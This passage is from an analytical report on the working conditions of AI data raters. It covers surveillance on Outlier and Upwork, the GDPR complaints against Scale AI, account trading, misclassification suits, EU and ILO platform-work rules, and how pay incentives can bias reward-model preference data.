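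The most important question for raters' judgements is whether these records affect who gets tasks. Carrer reports that an automated system assigns work on Outlier using data about performance and behaviour collected during tasks. If raters believe this, even unused recordings could influence them. A rater carefully comparing two long answers may hardly touch the keyboard for several minutes, and might worry that she looks idle. The interviews and the technical analysis make such an effect plausible, but the researchers did not measure whether monitoring changed anyone's ratings.

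### The complaints against Scale AI

On October 27, 2026, noyb filed five complaints against Scale AI under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. Each was on behalf of one Outlier worker (Rijo, 2026, *Scale AI faces 5 GDPR complaints over tracking of Outlier AI trainers*). Two went to the Austrian regulator and one each to the French, Italian and Dutch regulators. A company with a main establishment in the EU would normally deal with one lead regulator, but noyb says Scale AI has no such establishment, so each worker complained in the country where they live and work.

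The complaints make three allegations:

- Scale AI put trackers on workers' devices without a lawful basis. One of noyb's lawyers asked, "Why should LinkedIn or Facebook know which tasks you're working on?"
- It made workers go through repeated biometric checks by the verification company Persona, which collected identity documents and video of their faces.
- It did not answer workers who asked for copies of their personal data.

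Noyb wants the regulators to fine Scale AI and examine how the platform assigns tasks. A regulator that did so might obtain the actual assignment rules, which interviews can't provide.

Scale AI did not immediately respond to Reuters, but the next day it told The Register that the allegations were unfounded and inaccurate, and that Outlier disclosed its practices to contributors and required their consent. *The people training AI say they're being surveilled* (Popular AI, 2026) gives more of the company's reply, as reported by Reuters. Scale AI said that verification and monitoring prevented fraud, kept clients' information confidential and ensured accurate pay. It also said that it did not sell contributors' personal data or use it to train customers' models.

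Some of the practices noyb objects to appear in Outlier's own documents. Its March 2026 privacy policy allows Scale AI to collect identity documents, selfies, facial measurements and activity records, and to share personal information with social media and advertising networks for marketing. The parties therefore agree on part of what happens but disagree about whether it is lawful. If a worker would lose her job by refusing, she can click "agree" on a tracking notice without having made a free choice.

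The researchers measured which tools ran on the platform and where data went. Noyb alleges, partly based on those measurements, that the tracking, identity checks and failure to answer requests broke the law. Regulators had made no findings against Scale AI by early November 2026, so neither the technical results nor the legal claims have been officially confirmed.

### Screenshots on Upwork and Outlier

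Human freelancers are monitored too. On hourly contracts, Upwork freelancers can run an app that takes a screenshot at a random moment in each ten-minute period and counts keystrokes and mouse activity. The app records this in a work diary that both the freelancer and the client can see. The freelancer can delete a screenshot, but she loses the pay for that period. If the client permits it, she can also enter hours by hand, but Upwork's payment protection doesn't cover them. Fixed-price contracts don't need the diary, because the client is paying for a result.

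Outlier uses a separate screen-monitoring tool on some projects. According to Popular AI's account of the company's August 2026 notice, the tool takes an image about once a minute and sometimes records video. The images can include other tabs, notifications and information about third parties. Scale AI says it deletes ordinary images after seven days, unless it selects them for an investigation, and may keep video for 90 days.

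| Monitoring | What it collects | Who receives it | If the worker refuses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upwork's work diary | About six screenshots an hour, with counts of keystrokes and mouse activity | Upwork and the client | She can agree a fixed price, or log hours by hand without payment protection if the client permits it |
| Outlier's screen monitoring | About 60 images an hour, sometimes video | Scale AI | She can't do paid sessions on projects that require it |
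| Outlier's identity checks | Identity documents and images of the face | Persona and Scale AI | She can't get work on the platform |
| Trackers described in the complaints | IP addresses, identifiers and page details, and in some cases typing and mouse movements | Outside companies, including social networks | Noyb and Scale AI disagree about whether she has given valid consent |

Outlier's screen monitoring takes about ten times as many images as Upwork's diary, but how a company uses the images matters more than how many it takes. Upwork's diary mainly helps settle whether a freelancer worked the hours she billed, and it protects her if a client refuses to pay. According to Outlier's notice, its automated detections can lead to a suspended account or withheld payment, in severe cases after a single image.

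Scale AI states that this tool can't record the webcam, the microphone or any typing that isn't visible on the screen. The complaints' claim about keystrokes concerns the web trackers, so it doesn't contradict this. In the notice, Scale AI says it relies on its "legitimate interests" for screen monitoring, not on workers' consent, even though workers have to switch the tool on themselves. Its statements to the press about consent may refer to other forms of data collection.

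Mercor also monitors some raters. Katya had to accept its monitoring software without knowing which AI developer had bought her work, whereas a freelancer with a work diary at least knows which client can see her screenshots.

### The trade in accounts

Platforms have a real fraud problem. For AlgorithmWatch's *Scams and Shadow Workers*, Michael Bird and Nathan Schepers went undercover in Facebook and WhatsApp groups where people offer to buy, sell and rent accounts on Outlier, Prolific and similar platforms. The trade exists because Outlier pays people different rates in different countries. Someone in Kenya or India can earn more with a Spanish or Canadian account, and the account's owner takes a share.

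The reporters first posed as a Spanish resident called Bartolome. A man using the name Felix, who had a Kenyan phone number, asked for Bartolome's personal details to open an Outlier account. Felix planned to connect through a residential proxy, a service that makes internet traffic appear to come from a private home in another country. These proxies are harder to detect than ordinary virtual private networks, whose addresses are widely known. The reporters stopped when Outlier's system asked for photo identification.

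They also tried to buy an account. A seller asked for $70, then another $30, then another $50, and never handed over the account. In a separate test, they posed as an account owner offering 40% of the earnings to anyone who would do the work. At $35 an hour, the rate one seller advertised, the worker would keep $14. Six people from Kenya discussed the offer, and one said that the owner of a Canadian account was already giving him half.

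The investigation shows that people openly offer these arrangements, but it doesn't show how many raters work under someone else's name. Some sellers are clearly swindlers, and Felix's claim to produce ten false accounts a day is sales talk. Sharing an account can also be a favour between friends or relatives. In Bangladesh, one of Rahman and Sultana's interviewees began work under his older brother's identity because he was under 18. Another used a friend's computer in the United States to pass as American, and said he earned far more than he could with a Bangladeshi profile.

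Traded accounts can damage the data even if the hidden worker is competent. A developer that asks for raters from Spain may want to know what sounds natural there, or what people there find offensive. If somebody in Nairobi answers instead, the developer will record her judgement as a Spaniard's. Qualification tests don't help much if one person passes them and another does the tasks.

Outlier told AlgorithmWatch that every contributor has to pass identity verification before getting work, and that it uses "real-time behavioral signals" to detect fraud. Preventing fraud is a legitimate reason for at least some monitoring, but a weaker reason for letting an advertising network learn which page a rater has open. Paying the same rate everywhere would remove much of the incentive to trade accounts, though it would raise the company's costs or reduce pay in richer countries.

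Fraud checks also flag honest workers. Suppose 200 of 10,000 accounts are fraudulent, and a check flags 90% of them along with 2% of the honest ones. It would flag 180 fraudulent accounts and 196 honest ones, so more than half of the flagged accounts would belong to people who had done nothing wrong. Closing every flagged account automatically would do a lot of harm, and having a person review each one first might prevent most of it.

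One of the Bangladeshi freelancers may have been such a case. He moved to Japan to study and opened a new account because his old one had stopped working. The platform suspended both, and he assumed that its software had flagged him as someone using several identities.

### Losing access to work

Twelve of the 34 people in Rahman and Sultana's study said that automated systems had penalised or permanently banned them without enough explanation or human review. One was working on a chatbot meant to detect inappropriate language. He uploaded files containing sensitive phrases to test it, and the platform immediately flagged his account. He said a person who looked at the project would have understood.

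Another freelancer accepted a task that turned out to be a university assignment. The platform banned him for doing academic work, and he lost $45. He knew which rule he had broken, but thought it unfair that the platform had allowed the client to advertise the job. A clearer explanation of the ban would not have answered his complaint, which was about responsibility.

A rater can lose her income without losing her account. Faster raters may have claimed all the tasks in a batch, the client may have paused the project, or the intermediary may have removed her from the project without closing her account. Dzieza's reporting on Mercor describes work that ended suddenly in this way. These events can look the same to the rater, who sees only that she has no more tasks.

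Sometimes workers lose their work because an intermediary leaves their country. AlgorithmWatch reports that Remotasks, Outlier's sister platform, shut down all its business in Kenya in March 2024. According to *Auditing African Content Moderators' Working Conditions* (2026), Scale AI stopped operating in Kenya and Nigeria without warning its workers or paying them. This differs from disciplining a worker for poor ratings because no individual's behaviour could have prevented it.

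The distinction is harder to maintain when workers don't know what happened. Suppose a rater gives an unusual answer on Monday and her project disappears on Tuesday because the client has enough data. If nobody tells her why, she may blame her answer and avoid unusual ones on her next project. The company hasn't punished her, but this is still discipline in the sense used here, because she has changed her conduct based on what she expects the company to do. Her guessing resembles what Hatim Rahman found among freelancers who couldn't explain their scores.

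Outlier and similar companies have grounds for withholding some of their reasons for removing people from work. A man who managed a team of hidden workers told AlgorithmWatch that Outlier had blocked 40 of his accounts and that he couldn't work out how it had detected them. If the company had explained, he could have avoided the same mistake with new accounts. This is a reason to keep fraud checks secret, but it doesn't justify hiding the fact that a project has ended because the client stopped buying.

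### Unknown rules, unknown reasons and unknown clients

People often call platforms "opaque" without saying whether workers lack the general rules, the reason for a particular decision, or the client's identity. A worker can know one of these and not another. For example, a rater may have detailed instructions but not know why her tasks stopped. The man with the university assignment knew both the rule and the reason for his ban.

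| What the worker doesn't know | Freelancers on marketplaces | Raters at intermediaries |
|---|---|---|
| The rules | Partly hidden. Upwork publishes the main factors in its score, but not the exact formula that ranks profiles | Often hidden. Raters may not know how software assigns tasks or what keeps them in good standing |
| The reason for a decision | Often hidden after an automated suspension. After an ordinary contract, a freelancer can ask the client what went wrong | Often hidden when tasks stop, because demand, a pause and removal can look alike |
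| The client | Usually known, because the freelancer deals with the client directly | Often hidden behind the intermediary or a project name |

Each needs a different remedy. Publishing a ranking formula would help a freelancer plan her work, but she still wouldn't know why a fraud check had flagged her. A short message such as "the client has paused this project" would spare raters much of their guessing without revealing how quality scores work.

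Marketplaces and intermediaries largely share the first two problems, which supports the second premise. The hidden client is mainly a problem for raters, and experience with Upwork freelancers is a poor guide to its effects. AI developers have an ordinary commercial reason for secrecy, since a rival could learn a lot from a list of the tasks they pay for. An intermediary could protect that secret and still tell raters what kind of product they are working on.

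A rater comparing two answers about the dose of a painkiller needs to know at least who the answers are for. If they are for nurses, she might prefer the one with exact figures for different patients. If they are for the general public, she might prefer the one that gives the limit on the packet and says when to call a doctor. A freelancer writing a leaflet on the same subject would ask the client who would read it.

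## Dependence, contracts and legal rights

Two raters can work from the same queue under the same quality score and respond to that score differently. A student who rates chatbot answers for spare cash may ignore a warning about her score, while a mother who supports two children on the work may spend the evening rereading the guidelines. The mother is more dependent on the platform, meaning that she would lose more if she left it or it removed her.

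A rough calculation shows how dependence could affect a rater's answers. Suppose she believes that giving an unusual answer adds half a percentage point to her chance of removal. The cost she expects from giving it is:

expected cost = added chance of removal × loss from removal

If removal would cost the student $300, because she could soon find other evening work, the unusual answer costs her $1.50 on average. If it would cost the mother $9,000, the same answer costs her $45, more than four times the pay for a $10 task. Contracts and legal rights can change both the chance of removal and the size of the loss. A fair review beforehand makes removal over an honest answer less likely, while notice pay, or a record that other companies accept, reduces the loss.

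### What makes a worker dependent

The share of income from a platform is the easiest part of dependence to measure, but it can mislead. A programmer who earns everything through Upwork but has several job offers may be less dependent than a retired teacher who earns a fifth of her income from rating AI output and needs it for the rent. Dependence also rises when other work pays less or takes long to find, when few buyers want the worker's skills, and when she can't take her reputation to another platform.

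| Worker | Share of income | Outside options | Buyers | What she can take with her |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upwork freelancer with ten clients | Often large, but spread across the clients | Other marketplaces and direct clients | Many clients, one platform | Portfolio and references, but not her place in Upwork's search results |
| Generalist rater | Anything from pocket money to nearly all | Other intermediaries or local jobs | A few AI developers behind several intermediaries | Very little |
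| Specialist earning hundreds of dollars an hour | Small for a practising doctor, large for someone who has lost her main job | Usually good, unless her profession is shrinking | A few developers, perhaps only one wanting her specialty | Professional qualifications, but not her quality score |
| Employee of an outsourcing firm | Usually most of it | Depends on the local job market | One employer, which may itself depend on one client | An employment record and perhaps a reference |

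Having many clients makes an Upwork freelancer less dependent on each one, but not on Upwork. A freelancer with ten clients loses about a tenth of her income if one leaves, but she may lose all ten at once if Upwork closes her account. She can therefore risk annoying a client and still have good reason to worry about her Job Success Score.

Signing up with several intermediaries gives a generalist rater less protection than it seems to, because they sell to the same few developers. If she had three unrelated clients, each with a 10% chance of stopping work in a given month, the chance of all three stopping that month would be one in a thousand. But if three intermediaries are all filling one developer's order for mathematics tasks, and the developer has a 10% chance of cancelling it, she has a 10% chance of losing all three sources of work together.

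High pay doesn't make a specialist independent either. A lawyer who has lost her job might earn $120 an hour writing rubrics for 30 hours a week. If her next-best job pays $2,000 a week less and she needs six months to find something comparable, removal would cost her $52,000. A generalist who earns $15 an hour for the same hours and could replace the work in four weeks would lose $1,800. The generalist may still feel more pressure if she has no savings, since she could lose her home after four weeks without pay. A hospital doctor who rates answers for a few hours on Sundays has less to fear from removal than either of them.

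In an influential 1984 economic model by Carl Shapiro and Joseph Stiglitz, an employer who can't watch workers closely may pay more than the going rate. Workers then try harder because they have something to lose if they're caught slacking. A well-paid rater has the same reason to read carefully, but if the company checks her work against a flawed answer key, she also has more reason to give the answers she expects the key to contain.

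### Autonomy among remote freelancers

In *Good Gig, Bad Gig* (2019), Wood, Graham and colleagues studied how much freedom remote platform workers have in practice. They interviewed 107 people and surveyed 656 in six countries in South-East Asia and sub-Saharan Africa.

The workers had considerable freedom over when, where and how they worked, and many had varied and complex tasks. Platforms controlled them mainly after the work was done, through ratings and rankings that affected who got the next job. But they could also face low pay, isolation, irregular hours, overwork and lack of sleep. For example, a worker in Manila who needed a good rating from a client in New York might be free to choose her hours and still end up working at night.

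Skills and a good reputation gave some freelancers bargaining power, while others competed with many people around the world offering the same service. This fits Hatim Rahman's finding that freelancers' reactions to a score depended partly on how much they relied on the platform.

The study, which covers workers who value their autonomy, supports the first premise, that these mechanisms discipline freelancers. The point about autonomy applies less to raters, whose tasks are usually more standardised.

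### Who reports good pay and who reports bad pay

The most favourable evidence about rating comes from the companies that organise it. Gazetteer SF quotes a Scale AI spokesperson saying that the company was proud to offer flexible work and that contributors' feedback was "overwhelmingly positive". In the Oxford Economics survey that Scale AI published, nearly all American Outlier workers had other professional or academic activities, so many could probably cope with losing the work. But "academic activities" include studying, which may bring in no income.

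Advisor Perspectives reports that some specialists earn as much as $1,000 an hour, though Mercor's accounts suggest that such rates are unusual. Mercor's payments to contractors in the first half of 2026 average about $525 a week for each of the 30,000 people it says work there weekly. The number of workers may have changed during those months, and the average could reflect a few hours at a high rate or a full week at a low one.

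Labour organisations and researchers preparing legal action have published much less favourable figures. The American data workers surveyed by AWU-CWA and TechEquity earned a median of $15 an hour, and DiPLab's European sample earned about €1,200 a month on Outlier. Dissatisfied workers were probably more likely to take part in both studies, and Scale AI had an interest in publishing a favourable survey. The results can all be accurate, because a professor who rates answers on Sundays is in a very different position from a full-time generalist.

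Hourly pay also leaves out the value of flexibility. The economists Alexandre Mas and Amanda Pallais measured that value in *Valuing Alternative Work Arrangements* (2017) by offering applicants for call-centre jobs different combinations of pay and conditions. Most applicants would not accept lower pay to choose their own hours, but the average applicant would give up 20% of their wages to avoid an employer who set their schedule at short notice.

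Rating work can offer a choice of hours, which most of these applicants wouldn't pay for, along with uncertainty about when there will be work, which they would pay to avoid. An Outlier worker can log in whenever she likes, but she earns only when a batch of tasks appears. This suits the professor better than it suits somebody who has to be at the computer whenever work arrives. People who choose platform work may, however, want different things than call-centre applicants do.

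### Secrecy agreements

Raters commonly have to sign agreements not to disclose what they see, which may include an unreleased model. These agreements increase dependence, because a rater who can't describe her work can't easily use it to get another job.

An intermediary could reduce the harm without naming its client by certifying, for example, that a worker spent 800 hours assessing legal answers and that her quality score was in the top quarter. Another intermediary might still test her, but she would no longer look like a beginner.

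Secrecy can also stop raters from finding out whether others have the same problem. If three raters suspect that an answer key is wrong, comparing examples would help them decide, but their agreement may forbid this outside a company chat channel. American labour law gives most private-sector employees the right to discuss pay and working conditions with one another, but it does not protect independent contractors in this way, so raters' legal status affects how freely they can complain.

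### Employment at an outsourcing firm

An employment contract gives a worker more protection, but it doesn't guarantee good pay or a secure job. Sama, an outsourcing firm with a large office in Nairobi, employed people to label data and moderate content. Time magazine reported in 2023 that Sama workers who labelled toxic text for OpenAI took home about $1.32 to $2 an hour.

In April 2026, Sama announced that it would lay off 1,108 people in Nairobi after losing a contract with Meta, according to Capital FM's *Sama to lay off 1,108 Nairobi staff after Meta contract exit* (2026). Sama said it had tried to keep the contract. These workers had an employer, but their jobs depended on one American client they had no power to influence.

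The company issued redundancy notices under Kenya's Employment Act. The act requires at least a month's notice and severance pay of at least 15 days' wages for each completed year of service, so an employee with three years' service could claim 45 days' pay. Employment didn't prevent these workers from losing their jobs, but it reduced their financial loss. A contractor whose queue empties because a client has left usually gets neither notice nor severance.

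Seven months later, Sama was winding down and selling its assets. In *Former Meta and OpenAI Contractor Sama Liquidates, Citing Lawsuits*, Perrigo (2026) reported for Time that the company had blamed lawsuits in a letter to creditors. Liquidation weakens even good legal rights, because former employees with unpaid claims may have to compete with other creditors for what remains.

More than 100 of the company's former workers are seeking accountability for their working conditions, according to Nabiswa in *Outsourcing boom faces scrutiny over cost of digital labour*. A lawsuit described by Muthoni in *30 ex-Meta moderators sue for Sh3.6bn over trauma, exploitation claims* accuses Meta and Sama's Kenyan arm of abuse, intimidation and dismissing people who didn't comply. The moderators among the former workers removed harmful posts and did not rate AI output, so their trauma claims don't describe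 ordinary rating work.

Sama explained its collapse in its letter, but the loss of Meta's contract is another possible explanation. Legal costs may have caused the collapse of a firm that could have survived losing the contract, or losing the contract may have left it unable to pay for its defence. In either case, the collapse is weak evidence that labour rights by themselves destroy jobs.

### Misclassification cases in the United States

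Most raters at American intermediaries are independent contractors. In principle, a contractor runs her own business and accepts its risks in return for control over how she works. An employee gives up some of that control and gains rights such as a minimum wage and overtime pay. In a misclassification case, workers argue that a company called them contractors but controlled their work as an employer would.

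California has one of the stricter tests. It presumes that a worker is an employee unless the company proves all three of these conditions:

- **A:** she works free of the company's control and direction, in practice as well as on paper.
- **B:** she does work outside the company's usual business.
- **C:** she has an independent trade or business of the same kind.

Having ten clients of her own could help a company show that a designer meets condition C. The test would be harder to meet for a rater who found all her work through one intermediary, especially condition B, because the intermediary's business is selling what she produces. California exempts many freelance writers, translators and graphic designers from this test if they meet other requirements.

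Steve McKinney, a former Outlier worker, sued Scale AI, its top executives and the staffing firm HireArt in San Francisco in December 2024. According to the complaint, as described in New England Biz Law Update's *AI company sued for wage theft, misclassification* (2025), Scale AI promised recruits $25 to $40 an hour and then used algorithms to reduce or deny payments. McKinney's lawyers, Clarkson Law Firm, accuse the company in *Scale AI Misclassifies Workers* of paying thousands of people less than a living wage.

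King & Siegel's *Scale AI Pays $12.5 Million Over Claims It Built Its AI Pipeline* reports that Scale AI and McKinney settled for $12.5 million. McKinney alleged that Scale AI took periodic screenshots, reduced pay when a task took longer than estimated, and moved people to lower-paying projects without notice. The parties reached the settlement through mediation, and the court has given preliminary approval. The fund covers people who worked for Scale AI or through HireArt while living in California between December 10, 2020 and February 28, 2026.

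Scale AI denies liability, and because it settled, no court decided whether its raters were employees. King & Siegel, a law firm that represents workers and invites readers to contact it about similar claims, considers conditions A and B difficult for Scale AI to meet. The size of the settlement doesn't show whether the raters were employees, because a company may pay to avoid a small risk of a very large judgment, and $12.5 million is modest for a business that Meta's investment valued at over $29 billion. If 20,000 people shared the fund equally, each would receive $625 before legal fees.

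Dzieza reports in *Another AI data annotation company gets sued* that the law firm that sued Scale AI brought a similar class action against Surge AI in California in 2025. The complaint alleges that Surge AI tightly controls how and when contractors work and fails to pay for the extensive training and testing they complete before a project starts. If a rater spends five unpaid hours qualifying for a project and then works ten hours at $30 an hour, she earns $20 an hour overall.

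California's test would raise the same questions about Mercor. The company could argue that it only introduces independent experts to clients. The software that monitored Katya and her project managers' role would count against that argument, as would the fact that Mercor sells its contractors' work to AI developers.

Gazetteer SF reports that the US Department of Labor dropped an investigation into Scale AI, HireArt and Upwork in 2025. The department had been examining possible violations of the Fair Labor Standards Act, the federal law on minimum wages and overtime, since at least August 2024. Its decision leaves workers more reliant on state law and private lawsuits, though dropping an investigation doesn't clear a company. A rater in Texas, for example, can't claim from a settlement for Californians, even if she did the same tasks for the same pay.

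### What the EU directive gives raters

The European Union's Platform Work Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2831* (2024), deals separately with employment status and algorithmic management, so raters who really are self-employed keep most of the protections against automated decisions.

The directive presumes that a person is an employee of a platform if the facts indicate direction and control under national law, unless the platform proves otherwise. It therefore requires evidence of control first, unlike California's test, which presumes employment from the start. Screen monitoring and strict time limits could be evidence of control over a rater, while her freedom to refuse tasks and work for a competitor would suggest that she is self-employed. National courts may well reach different conclusions about the same platform.

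The presumption of employment doesn't apply to tax, criminal or social security proceedings unless a member state extends it. For contracts already running on December 2, 2026, it covers only the period from that date. *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection* (Simet and Bacciarelli, 2026), an article by two Human Rights Watch researchers, cites a European Commission estimate that platforms wrongly classify one in five of their workers as independent contractors. By that estimate, most platform workers would remain self-employed even if every court applied the presumption correctly.

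| Protection | Employee | Genuinely self-employed rater |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on collecting personal data, including a ban on processing data about emotions or private conversations | Yes | Yes |
| Information about monitoring and automated decisions | Yes | Yes |
| Right to transfer ratings and other work data | Yes | Yes |
| Human decision before suspension or account closure | Yes | Yes |
| Explanation and human review of automated decisions | Yes | Yes, unless she is also a "business user" |
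| Private channel for contacting other workers | Yes | Yes |
| The directive's health and safety duties | Yes | No |
| Minimum wage, paid leave and other national employment rights | Yes | Generally no |

The exception for business users does not cover every freelancer. Its definition, which comes from a 2019 EU regulation, is limited to people who use an online service to offer goods or services to consumers in the course of their business. A designer who sells wedding invitations through a platform might qualify. The exception probably doesn't apply to a rater whose work goes to an AI developer, because she is not selling to consumers.

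Suppose a self-employed rater in Milan loses her Outlier account after giving several unusual answers, and Italian law applies the directive. Scale AI should already have told her which data its systems use to make decisions about her, and the main factors in those decisions and their weight. A person has to make the decision to close her account. She must receive written reasons by the day the closure takes effect, and can then ask for a review. Scale AI has two weeks to give her a reasoned written reply. If the decision violated her rights, Scale AI has to correct it or compensate her.

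Her position is less clear if the account stays open but tasks stop arriving. The right to an explanation covers decisions that software makes or supports, including those about access to assignments. She could therefore ask why a system stopped offering her work. Whether a person must make that decision depends on whether losing tasks harms her as much as a suspension would. A court might accept that it does if she had only one project. If the AI developer has stopped buying data, there may be no decision about her to review.

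The directive also requires that the people who oversee the software have the training and authority to override automated decisions, and it bars the platform from dismissing or otherwise punishing them for doing so. A reviewer who could lose her job for reinstating too many workers would be unlikely to review decisions independently.

Information alone won't necessarily produce better ratings. Telling a rater that agreement with test items counts more than speed could spare her the guesswork that Hatim Rahman saw among freelancers, but it could also encourage her to focus on predicting the answer key. The directive doesn't require companies to use correct answer keys, though a worker who receives reasons for a low score has a better chance of exposing an error in the key.

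The right to transfer ratings has practical limits too. A rater could ask Outlier to send her performance data to Mercor, but Mercor would not have to trust it. A company can learn little from a score of 94% if it doesn't know how hard the tasks were. Portability would reduce dependence more if intermediaries agreed on a common format or accepted the results of one another's tests.

### Platforms based outside the EU

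The directive covers work performed in the EU, regardless of where the platform has its headquarters or which law the contract names. It therefore covers a rater in Milan working for a San Francisco company, but not a rater in Nairobi working for a company in Milan.

Outlier appears to meet the definition of a digital labour platform, because it organises paid work online at a client's request and uses automated monitoring or decision-making. An AI developer that hires its own raters might not, since it has no outside client. Upwork does more than publish advertisements, because it scores freelancers, ranks their profiles and can monitor their hours, but it could argue that freelancers and clients organise the work between themselves.

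Platforms can't avoid the rules by engaging workers through a staffing firm. Member states must give people who contract with such a firm the same protection as people who contract directly with the platform. Where appropriate, member states can also make the two companies jointly liable, so that a worker doesn't have to find out which of them made a decision.

But these rights depend on national law. Citing EUobserver, Haász (2026) reported for the Hungarian news site 444 that only Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia met the directive's deadline of December 2, 2026. Malta and Cyprus already had laws on the employment status of platform workers, and Bulgaria, Sweden and Czechia had adopted parts of the directive. A day before the deadline, Simet and Bacciarelli counted eight countries, including Germany and Denmark, that had not published draft legislation.

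A directive binds governments, and an individual generally can't enforce it against a private company until her country adopts it into national law. A rater in Berlin may therefore have weaker rights than one in Milan doing the same work for the same platform. The European Commission can take governments that miss the deadline to court, but fining Germany would not restore a rater's access to her Outlier account.

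### Rights to data and to contest a decision

Raters in the EU already have rights under the GDPR, the privacy law behind noyb's complaints. The law can apply to a company outside the EU if that company monitors the behaviour of people in the EU. A rater can ask for a copy of her personal data, which could include quality scores and activity records, and the company normally has a month to respond.

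In a 2017 case about an accountancy exam, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a candidate's written answers and the examiner's comments were his personal data, but the exam questions were not. By analogy, a rater might be able to obtain her answers and a checker's remarks, but not the test items. She could then challenge a mistaken correction while the company kept using its test.

The GDPR also restricts fully automated decisions that have serious effects on people. Such decisions are lawful in some cases, such as when a contract makes them necessary. Even then, the worker can ask for a person to intervene, and she can explain her side and contest the result.

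A company could have a manager approve every removal that its software recommends, then argue that the decisions were not "solely" automated. In a 2023 case about credit scores, the Court of Justice made that argument harder by ruling that producing a score can itself be an automated decision if another company relies heavily on it. The Platform Work Directive's right to an explanation also covers decisions that software merely supports.

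Dutch regulators fined Uber €825 million in August 2026 for using automated systems to fire drivers, Simet and Bacciarelli report. The fine came before the directive's deadline, so workers in countries that missed the deadline still have some protection. But the regulators had the power to investigate a large company, while an individual rater may struggle even to find out whether software made the decision that ended her work.

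### The new international convention

On June 12, 2026, the International Labour Organization (ILO), the United Nations labour agency, adopted Convention No. 193 on platform work. Human Rights Watch's *ILO Adopts Landmark Treaty on Gig Work* (2026) gives the vote as 406 to 8 with 36 abstentions. *ILO Adopts Convention Governing Platform Workers*, by Littler, a law firm that represents employers, gives 38 abstentions and notes that the United States voted against it.

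Eurofound's *Adoption of ILO Convention No. 193* (2026) reports that the convention covers employees and self-employed people, whether they work online or in person. Digital Watch's *ILO adopts Decent Work in the Platform Economy Convention 2026* mentions online freelancing and data work. Governments that ratify the convention must base employment status on how people actually work and define the shared responsibilities of platforms and any intermediaries.

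A worker can request a written explanation of an automated decision that significantly harms her. For matters such as non-payment, suspension or termination, she can also request a review with "appropriate human involvement", as Wolters Kluwer's *Same Algorithm, Different Rights?* explains. This is looser than the EU rule, which requires a person to make the decision to suspend someone. Under the looser rule, a suspended rater might spend two weeks without income before a person reviewed her case.

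The disclosure rules are also looser. Bot Populi points out that the convention requires platforms to tell workers about automated systems but doesn't specify what the information must contain. A government could require platforms to explain the main factors in a quality score, or only to disclose that the score exists. How much workers learn will depend largely on how readily governments accept claims of commercial secrecy.

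The convention binds only countries that ratify it. *Decent Work in the Platform Economy Convention 2026* (2026), a legal analysis, examines the risk that platforms will use contracts or a choice of court to avoid the convention's protections. If Kenya ratified it, a rater in Nairobi could gain new legal rights but would still find it difficult to enforce them against a company with no office or assets in Kenya.

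### Objections from platforms

Platform companies argue that employment rules would take away the flexibility that attracts people to the work. Neither the convention nor the directive bans self-employment, and employees can have flexible hours, but having to pay for waiting time could still make the work less flexible. Suppose 1,000 raters are logged in but there is work for only 400. Paying all of them $15 an hour would cost $15,000 an hour, compared with $6,000 for paying only those who are working. The company would probably limit how many people could log in. The 400 would have steadier work, and the other 600 would lose the chance to earn a little when demand rose.

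That argument concerns employment status and doesn't justify denying self-employed raters an explanation when a platform removes them. Companies worry that explaining removals would help people cheat, including those who trade accounts. But the EU rules require the main factors in a decision and the grounds for it, which a company can provide without publishing its test items or fraud-detection code. Courts can also order disclosure of confidential evidence while keeping it from the public.

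Human review costs money. Suppose a platform with 900,000 registered workers removed 1% of them every month and spent 20 minutes reviewing each case. It would need 3,000 hours of work a month, or about 19 full-time reviewers. Cases involving a disputed rubric may take longer, but a company of Scale AI's size could afford even three times as many reviewers. The benefit could be considerable. In Human Rights Watch's survey of platform workers in Texas, nearly a third said an algorithm had deactivated them at least once, and nearly half of those said they were later cleared. These figures are self-reported, and mistaken deactivations may be more or less common among raters.

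The hardest objection to stronger rights is that companies can move the work elsewhere. An intermediary can often send an English-language comparison task to another country within minutes, whereas a delivery company needs couriers in the city it serves. Moving the work is harder when it requires someone who knows Italian law or recognises natural Estonian. Stronger rights in Europe could therefore protect specialists and speakers of smaller languages while pushing some generalist work to countries with weaker rules.

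## What these pressures do to the feedback data

An employer who rewards the part of a job that is easy to measure may get less of the rest. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) works out when this happens. In one of its examples, a teacher whose pay depends on pupils' test scores has a reason to drill the basic skills on the test and spend less time on creative thinking or good writing. In another, a factory worker on piece rates may make more goods of lower quality.

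In the model, the tasks compete for a worker's attention, so a higher reward for one draws attention away from the others. The harder it is to measure a task, the weaker the reward should be for anything that competes with it. Sometimes the employer does best by paying a fixed wage, even if it can measure some of the work well. This assumes people will do a reasonable amount of work without a bonus.

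An intermediary can easily measure how fast a rater works and how often she agrees with test items or other raters, but not whether she looked up a drug dose before approving it. Suppose a project pays $5 per comparison. A rater can read the two answers in 10 minutes, or read them and check their factual claims in 20. Checking raises her accuracy on difficult comparisons from 60% to 80%. On test items, which usually have obvious answers, it raises her score only from 92% to 94%, both above the 90% pass mark.

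She earns $30 an hour if she only reads and $15 if she checks. If she only reads, the company's records would show a fast rater with a good score. Management could therefore change raters' judgements, as stated in the third premise, even if every rater is honest and competent.

A flat hourly wage would remove the penalty for checking, though it would also remove a reason to work quickly. Holmstrom and Milgrom suggest another remedy, which is to separate the easily measured tasks from the others and assign them to different jobs. A worker on piece rates could flag answers with missing sections or the wrong format, while another on a fixed wage checked the facts. The theory doesn't predict how large the effect on ratings would be.

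### Random mistakes and shared mistakes

A rater who doesn't check might choose almost at random, or she might fall back on a habit such as picking the longer answer. These have very different effects on a reward model. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, which links a reward model's scores to raters' choices, if a share *p* of raters prefers answer A to answer B, the scores that fit best differ by

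*r*(A) − *r*(B) = ln(*p* / (1 − *p*))

Suppose answer A is correct, answer B is wrong but longer, and careful raters prefer A 70% of the time.

| Raters | Support for the correct answer | Difference in scores |
|---|---|---|
| All are careful | 70% | 0.85 |
| 15% of choices flip at random | 64% | 0.58 |
| 40% always pick the longer answer, the rest are careful | 42% | −0.32 |

With random flips, support for A, the correct answer, is 0.70 × 0.85 + 0.30 × 0.15 = 64%. The reward model still scores A higher, but by a smaller margin. When 40% of raters always pick the longer answer, only the careful 60% choose A, and support falls to 0.60 × 0.70 = 42%. The reward model now scores the wrong answer higher. More ratings from the same mix of people would only make the estimate of 42% more precise.

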